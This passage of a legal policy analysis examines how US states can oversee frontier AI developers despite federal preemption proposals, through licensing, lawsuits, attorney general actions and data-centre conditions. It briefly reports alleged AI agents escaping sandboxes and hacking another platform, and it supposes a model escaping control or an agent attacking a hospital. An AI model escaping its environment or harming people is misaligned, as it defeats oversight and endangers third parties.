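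The state medical board could adopt the same two sentences for every doctor it licenses, with reports going to the board. The rule would cover private clinics and, in a large state, tens of thousands of doctors, which might be enough business to persuade a developer to cooperate with a tester. It would also attract more objections. The FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive duties on developers concerning evaluation. A developer would argue that the rule imposes such a duty in practice, because its model must be tested before any doctor can use it. The board could answer that it disciplines only doctors and that the tests take place after release. The board probably has the better argument, but the question is open.

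A doctor in a small practice cannot commission tests, so the board would have to publish a list of models with current reports. If practising doctors control the board, the state health department should approve the list, to avoid the antitrust problem North Carolina's dental board had. The department could also make the testing rule a condition of hospital licences, since hospitals can more easily afford a tester than individual doctors can.

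The state's powers as employer and as licensor differ most when a rule concerns speech. A state hospital can probably forbid its psychiatrists to recommend chatbots to patients during appointments, because under *Garcetti* a public employer controls what its staff say as part of their jobs. A medical board rule that forbade every psychiatrist in the state to recommend chatbots, but allowed warnings against them, would probably fail under *Chiles* because it would favour one side of a professional disagreement.

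From the incident reports, the state would learn quickly about harm to patients, perhaps before the developer did. The reports would not cover events inside the company, because a doctor has no way of knowing that someone has stolen a model's weights or that an unreleased model has escaped its developer's control.

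## General law and control of data-centre sites

In a lawsuit, a court can order an AI developer to hand over test results and emails, which can show what happened inside the company in a way that a doctor's incident reports cannot. The court can also make the developer pay for careless training. Most of the law behind such suits is older than AI, and the 2026 preemption proposals all preserve it in some form. States also control much of what a developer needs to build a data centre, including land, water and electricity. They can use both powers even if the developer sells nothing to the state.

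### When is a law general?

A negligence claim over a chatbot clearly falls under general law, because negligence law also covers cars and staircases. A law that applies an old rule specifically to AI is harder to classify. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The rule covers only automated tools, but its principle goes back at least to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that employers may not use tests that disproportionately exclude Black applicants and have no connection to the job.

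Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* uses bias-audit laws to show how hard it can be to tell whether a law is generally applicable. A bias-audit law applies a general anti-discrimination principle, but its text is specific to AI, and the White House framework of March 2026 does not specify whether the principle or the text decides. The article adds that the term "generally applicable" has no history in preemption statutes and may come from religious-freedom cases, where it describes laws that do not target religion.

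Arbitration law offers a closer precedent. The Federal Arbitration Act lets states apply ordinary contract rules to arbitration agreements, but not rules that single them out. Montana required notice of an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on a contract's first page, and the Supreme Court struck this down in *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996). In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), it also rejected a Kentucky rule that did not mention arbitration but disfavoured it in practice. A court that followed these cases would judge the hiring audit by its text, and might also distrust a neutrally worded law that only AI companies could break.

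A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring audits of every large employer's selection methods, including interviews and paper tests. That would cost employers more and attract more opponents. Under the two House bills, the city could instead rely on the exceptions for rules on the use of AI, because the audit requirement applies to employers that use the tool. Those exceptions do not cover developers' duties before release, so the meaning of "general" matters most for those duties.

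The White House framework would also protect the use of AI for anything "lawful if performed without AI" from undue burdens. Just Security objects that this ignores how AI can change the scale and nature of an activity. Setting prices is lawful, for example, but competitors that feed their data into one pricing algorithm can coordinate in ways that antitrust law was not written to address.

### The chatbot suits

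Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

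In filings that George Mason University quotes, the defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, that Character.AI was a service and not a product, and that they owed no legal duty. The judge allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech but, as National Law Review reports, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. No jury heard the case. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot's maker settled several such suits without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026).

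Most of the later suits concern ChatGPT. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

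By June 2026 a California court had grouped a dozen ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Five of the eight discussed in the plaintiffs' motion claim wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but that name doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, families need to prove only that it was defective, not that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. If the families can't establish that a chatbot is a product, they can still sue for negligence.

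In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case over ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder-suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

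Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, may be another defence, but it fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the answers. Social media companies have a stronger claim to it. Yet according to Boies Schiller Flexner, a court recently let a verdict against Meta stand because it treated the platform's design as separate from the content on it. Meta expects to win on appeal.

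Developers have also won under general law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over false statements ChatGPT made about a man, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, according to Quinn Emanuel. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims in the social media litigation. Institutions that bear the indirect costs of a product may therefore find it harder to win claims than the people it hurt.

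The suits may already have changed the product. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress, and these changes were not confined to California. OpenAI also had other reasons to act, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

### Suits by attorneys general and advocacy groups

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Florida also wants a judge to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC. Iowa's suit comes closest to addressing model development, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

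Eight of the nine attorneys general are Republicans. Florida and Nebraska both sued, even though frontier AI bills in those states had stalled or shrunk under White House pressure. An attorney general can sue without a new vote from the legislature, and the Commerce Department is unlikely to include a general deceptive-practices statute, which also covers products such as used cars, on its list of burdensome AI laws. Enforcing existing law therefore seems to withstand federal political pressure better than passing new legislation.

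In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices of every kind. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against the companies but no damages. It alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later.

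An injunction could apply to unreleased models, which few other state powers can reach. The groups first have to show that they were entitled to sue. Since 2004 the statute has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the conduct. The groups then have to persuade a single judge to supervise how five of the world's richest companies build AI, and the judge could well decide that this is the legislature's job.

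### The White House limit on misuse claims

The White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader warning in the framework against open-ended liability. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) interprets the framework as shielding developers from lawsuits. "Penalise" might cover only fines and prosecutions, but if it also covers damages, whether the limit applied to a current case would depend on who did the harm.

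| Suit | Direct cause of the harm | Would the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Raine against OpenAI | The user killed himself | Probably not, since suicide is not a crime |
| Gavalas against Google | The user killed himself; his father says Gemini also encouraged him to plan an attack | Probably not to the death |
| Murder-suicide suit against OpenAI | The user killed someone else and himself | Probably to the murder, not the suicide |
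| Florida State University shooting | A gunman used ChatGPT before the attack | Yes |
| Canadian school shooting | A mass shooter used ChatGPT before the attack | Yes |

Developers already have defences to the last two claims. Courts rarely hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Canadian families, by contrast, allege that OpenAI chose not to alert the police to the shooter's violent conversations (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). Ordinary negligence law would let a court treat the cases differently if the evidence showed that OpenAI knew more about one attacker than the other, whereas the White House limit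 would end both cases.

Supporters can point to the 2005 law in which Congress shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. But that law has exceptions, such as for sellers that knowingly break gun-sale laws, and the framework proposes none.

The limit would matter most for catastrophes. If a customer used a model to make a biological weapon, the limit would protect the developer, even if the developer had skipped tests that would have revealed the danger. If the developer lost control of its own agent and the agent attacked a hospital, the limit might not protect the developer, because there might be no third party to blame.

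Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft contains no such limit and preserves common-law remedies, so a shooting victim could still sue a developer, even over decisions made during training. The developer could cite its compliance with the draft's federal duties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists, as evidence of care. It could also argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a verdict against it would obstruct a choice the federal rules had left open. An ordinary suit would probably survive, since most plaintiffs would argue that the developer should have taken more care, not that it should have used a method federal officials had rejected.

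### Liability afterwards or tests beforehand

A state may want independent tests of each frontier model every six months and incident reports within 72 hours. Negligence law does not impose a timetable, but it can make skipping the tests expensive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could likewise find that a careful developer would have hired outside testers, even if its competitors had not.

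Negligence law would do little to get incidents reported. A developer that warns its customers may reduce its liability, but it also gives evidence to people who might sue. Ordinary negligence law does not require it to tell the state. Lawyers can obtain records of an incident once a suit is under way, but that may be years after the incident.

A state attorney general could drop a deceptive-practices case against an AI developer in return for tests every six months and reports within 72 hours, and a judge could enforce the agreement. There is a precedent in the 1998 settlement between the main tobacco companies and 46 states, in which the companies accepted advertising limits that legislatures would have struggled to impose. An AI developer could not easily argue that terms it had signed were preempted regulation, though it might if Congress had expressly barred states from requiring audits.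 To get such terms, the state needs a case strong enough to worry the developer.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that a developer knows its models better than any legislature does and can choose the precautions that work. Liability also suits everyday harms because OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to compensate hundreds of families. But developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. According to the complaint in San Francisco, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that would be bankrupt after $50 billion of damage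 has no financial reason, beyond its own survival, to prevent a disaster costing $500 billion.

Victims of a catastrophe might also be unable to win a lawsuit. The families in the chatbot cases have transcripts, but after a biological attack, investigators may never learn which model the attacker consulted.

The delay between harm and judgment weakens liability further. Several of the ChatGPT suits blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, before a court had decided whether it was defective. A fine or award two years later can still influence how a company builds its next model, but it cannot stop the release of a dangerous one. Required tests can stop a release if the testers look for the right danger and someone acts on what they find. A developer may run only the listed tests, but liability corrects for this because a jury can consider precautions that no rule mentioned.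 The two work best together, and the House drafts would preserve more of the states' power to impose liability than of their power to require testing.

### What states control at a data-centre site

The December 2025 order promised to spare state law on data centres, except from general permitting reform, so the White House could still ask Congress to speed up permits for large projects of every kind. The March framework combined faster data-centre construction with protecting consumers from higher energy prices, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither House bill mentions data centres in its exceptions, so a state would have to defend its site rules as general law.

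States and their local governments have four main powers over a site:

- Land use: cities and counties decide through zoning whether and where a data centre can go up.
- Water: many states require permits for large withdrawals, including water for cooling.
- Electricity: state commissions set retail tariffs. In 2025 Ohio's commission made new data centres on one utility's network pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less.
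- Tax relief: states can waive sales tax on servers and chips. Virginia's exemption cost it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

Washington regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, so it could narrow the third power without passing an AI statute.

A state can offer an AI developer far more by hosting its data centres than by buying its products. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced that xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, would invest more than $20 billion in a data centre in Southaven. The state agreed to exempt the project from sales tax on computing equipment and from corporate income and franchise taxes. If half of the investment went on equipment, the exemption from the 7 per cent sales tax alone would be worth $700 million, about forty times what California State University agreed to pay OpenAI for ChatGPT.

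### Would a safety condition survive?

A state can refuse a data centre because it would strain the grid or deplete an aquifer, but its position is weaker if it refuses because the developer will not let outsiders test its models. The best guide is nuclear power, where only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste.

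In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont statutes that let the legislature close the Vermont Yankee reactor, after finding that lawmakers' real concern was radiation. The Supreme Court has since become less willing to search for hidden motives. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) it upheld a state ban on uranium mining, and three of the six justices in the majority thought judges should not ask why the state had passed it. A condition requiring model testing would fail even under that approach, because its text would mention models.

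Under section 121, a rule against training untested models at a site would count as regulating development. The FRONTIER Act would bar the rule more directly, as an outside audit. No federal statute is in force, so a state could attach this condition to a building permit today, but it could also require the tests directly.

The Constitution also limits the conditions a government can attach to a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple could replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their property. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the project's effects, and later added that it must be roughly proportional to them. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), it applied the same limits to conditions set by legislatures. These cases concern demands for land or money, not duties to test AI models. A developer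 could argue that giving outsiders access to its models takes its trade secrets, which can count as property. That argument is untested for AI, but if courts accepted it, the government would have trouble connecting a model-safety condition to a data centre's traffic, noise or water use.

Tax relief is safer because the developer can refuse it, but a state that grants it could not claim to be an ordinary buyer or seller. In *New Energy v. Limbach* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Ohio was acting as a government, not as a market participant, when it gave a tax credit for ethanol.

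### Would the developer build elsewhere?

A state could write the testing and reporting terms into an incentive agreement:

> In return for tax relief, the Company will let an independent tester examine every six months each frontier model it trains at the site, and will report serious incidents involving those models to the State within 72 hours.

Such an agreement would cover models that the developer never sells, including any it uses only internally. A purchase contract could not safely do that. As long as no federal statute is in force, the agreement would probably stand. Section 121 might not preempt it if officials negotiated it without a statute requiring the terms. The FRONTIER Act's broader wording would be much harder to avoid, and its purchasing exception would not apply, because the state is not buying anything.

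The developer could avoid the terms by training somewhere else. Southaven is across the state line from xAI's sites in Memphis, Tennessee, so the company could keep its buildings in Mississippi and do the covered training in Tennessee. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the data-centre investment that received the state's tax exemption would not have come without it. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a company will move to another state to save a few per cent of its costs. It might also move to keep testers away from its most valuable secrets, and other states would readily accept the project without requiring tests.

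Developers have less choice of where to build when power is scarce, because a site with a grid connection ready now may be worth more to them than a tax exemption two years from now. A state with spare electricity could ask more of them than a state without it, but only before construction. Once the servers are running, the developer is less able to leave, but by then the state has usually signed away its right to add conditions.

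The company that signs the agreement is often not the AI developer. For example, Anthropic trains models in Amazon's data centres in Indiana. Amazon could promise to secure the building, but it would need Anthropic's consent to promise that Claude will be tested.

A condition about the site itself has a better chance of surviving preemption. A state could require any operator of a large data centre to protect its buildings and servers against theft and sabotage, whether the servers hold bank records or model weights. This would be a general law, clearly connected to the site and outside the FRONTIER Act's list of forbidden subjects. It would make models harder to steal, but it would not give the state information about what they can do.
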